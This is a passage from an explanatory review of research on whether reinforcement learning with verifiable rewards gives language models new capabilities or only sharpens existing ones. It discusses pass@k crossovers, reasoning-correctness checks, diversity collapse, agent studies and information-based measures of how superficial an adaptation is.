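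Each of the other designs also leaves out something important. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained almost entirely on biographies, so they had little of the general language ability that might help a model combine facts. Dai and colleagues used existing models and real facts, but taught those facts through repeated question-and-answer pairs. Models may store facts learned this way differently from facts learned from ordinary text. Xu and colleagues trained only the projector, on one kind of question, whereas developers usually train vision-language models on several tasks, including captioning.

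These experiments are therefore much better for finding what can cause a failure than for estimating how often it happens. By removing the shared properties, researchers can identify a cause that they could not find by comparing ready-made models. But a 90% failure rate on chaining questions about newly memorised genes is weak evidence of how often a current model fails to use its knowledge of robins.

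A more realistic test of inheritance could build on the invented taxonomy. Researchers could add sentences that name the categories and give each one its own properties, with a few exceptions like the penguin. They could then use new wording to check that a model recalls the category and its property, and ask about members whose properties the text never stated. Sobotka and colleagues note that their design can include category names.

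## Whether further training adds a capability or makes it easier to use

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems before further training and 60% after. The training may have taught the model something new or made it more likely to use what it already had. Experiments with invented facts can separate these explanations, but separating them is harder with an existing model because even a little further training supplies some information.

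*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early answer, called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in *pretraining*, the first stage, when it learns to predict ordinary text, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 prompts and carefully chosen answers. People compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and in 65% of cases when the comparison was with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

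A thousand examples can't have taught the model most of the facts in its answers, so the knowledge must have come largely from pretraining. But people's preferences also depend on style, and the experiment doesn't rule out that longer training on harder tasks could add capabilities.

### Solving a problem at least once

Since 2025, much of the debate has been about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Because the model learns only from its own attempts, the method may be strengthening abilities the model already has rather than adding new ones.

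Researchers test this by giving the original model, called the base model, many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%.

In practice researchers don't know *p*. They collect *n* attempts, count the number *c* that are correct, and estimate

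pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of these contain only wrong attempts. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The researchers then average over all the problems.

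In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this test on models with 7 to 32 billion weights, with tasks in mathematics, programming and mathematical problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

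The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B during one training run. The figures are the percentage of 821 new competition problems that it solved.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but does not give it new reasoning abilities.

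The test can detect an added ability. A small model trained on solutions written by a much stronger one scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. But the decline after reinforcement learning did not always occur. Yue and colleagues also compared six versions of the training method, and models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on the problems in the table.

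### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier example had sound reasoning, the score would fall from 0.78 to 0.5.

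One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up with enough attempts when only the final answer had to be right. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

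Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion weights to judge the reasoning. They had it check each solution several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. The standard required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the model may still have marked some base-model solutions wrong for skipping steps.

Lucky guesses also can't explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The base models also caught up in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

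### Longer training, and gains hidden by losses

Another reply is that the training was too short. The best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models for longer. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), ProRL expanded the set of problems a model could solve, especially where the starting model was weak. Wen and colleagues report that the project found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k.

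*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested the ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with training data. The model did better than its base model when given a few attempts per problem but worse when given more, with the crossover somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Prolonged training had therefore not removed the crossover in mathematics.

Yang also found that many published crossovers are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers usually limit the length of a solution and count an unfinished one as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. Among nine trained models tested at common limits, only one narrowly showed a statistically reliable crossover, and none did after correcting for multiple tests. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Yang found reliable crossovers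 in two models with 1.5 billion weights but no reliable loss in two with 7 billion.

Average scores don't show that training can improve a model on some problems and make it worse on others. The ProRL model's base had solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After the training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Yang found that performance on hard problems improved on average, but that the models stopped solving 2–3% of the problems their base models had solved. On these problems they kept giving the same wrong answer. They still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, so a bad first step was not the only difficulty.

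Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Averages had hidden these gains because a larger number of problems stopped being solvable. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Their method gives most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves in eight attempts. With this method, pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems), whereas ordinary training lowered it.

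A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose. The training contained no correct solutions, so it could only make wrong attempts less likely. This suggests that the model could already produce at least some of the right solutions, though it may also have learned something general from training against its errors.

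*AuXSpec* gives stronger evidence that training can add a capability. A model with 27 billion weights learned through reinforcement learning to write precise, checkable descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might reduce it further.

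### When small improvements add up

The two explanations are hard to separate when a problem takes many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* points out that the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the chain about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it completes the chain about 12% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed before, even with 256 attempts.

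Experiments with *agents*, models that act over several turns, show something similar. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Yet when both faced the same situation, the trained agent chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game. After the researchers inserted an error, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly made the agents better at recovering from mistakes, and their advantage shrank or disappeared when they had few turns.

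Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested agents on questions that require two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 and the base agent solved 77. The two agents differed on six questions, five of which only the trained agent solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but a split of five to one could easily arise by chance (p = 0.22 by a sign test).

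The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on whether a model has combined steps before. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models without those examples did not improve, although they could do each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

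### Where the dispute stands

Studies of hidden states have not resolved the disagreement. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that became linked to reasoning only during training. Those features may be new, or the model may have begun to use existing ones for reasoning.

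Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, tries to settle the question with a proof. Liu treats a model as a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, and assumes that training changes only how often the model uses each strategy. If each strategy can solve some problem that no other strategy can, then any training that raises average success on the first attempt must lower success on at least one problem. The proof explains how training can improve success on some problems while reducing it on others. It can't show that training never adds an ability, because its assumptions rule out learning a new strategy or getting better at an old one.

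As of late 2026, no single answer fits all the results. In mathematics, reinforcement learning has mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes, and has often left them unable to solve a few others. The evidence that it adds a capability is stronger for tasks where the starting model is weak and for tasks that require long sequences of actions. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so the results may differ for much larger models.

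### How many attempts, and how much training

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having a capability. A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. With unlimited attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Zhai and colleagues define what an agent can do as what it solves at least once in unlimited attempts. If this definition is taken literally, almost any model already has almost every ability, and no training could add one.

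Whether training counts as adding a capability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model initially produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success did not help, but rewarding each correct step raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper describes this as learning a new behaviour. But at 0.5%, the base model would have about a 72% chance of producing the behaviour at least once in 256 attempts, so it would often pass the test Yue and colleagues used.

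Pass@k is also unsuitable for yes/no questions. A model that answers "Do robins have air sacs?" at random will be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, so pass@k can't show whether training on images taught a model about taxonomy. Pass@k can also miss knowledge, since a model may never generate an answer that a probe ranks first.

The amount of further training needs a limit too. Harding and Sharadin judge it by the computation it takes. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, instead measure information, as the length of the shortest program that makes a model reach a given score. That length includes any examples, prompts or new weights in the program.

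A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to adapt Olmo3-32B to score 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program that short can't teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B must already have had most of what it needed. But a smaller model, SmolLM3, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. These lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program might exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled point at which an adaptation stops being superficial.

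Length is an even poorer guide for a single fact. The sentence "Robins have air sacs." takes only 168 bits in ordinary text encoding, so a very short program could supply the fact itself. To find out whether further training taught the model such a fact or brought out what it already knew, a researcher has to check whether the training material stated or implied the fact.
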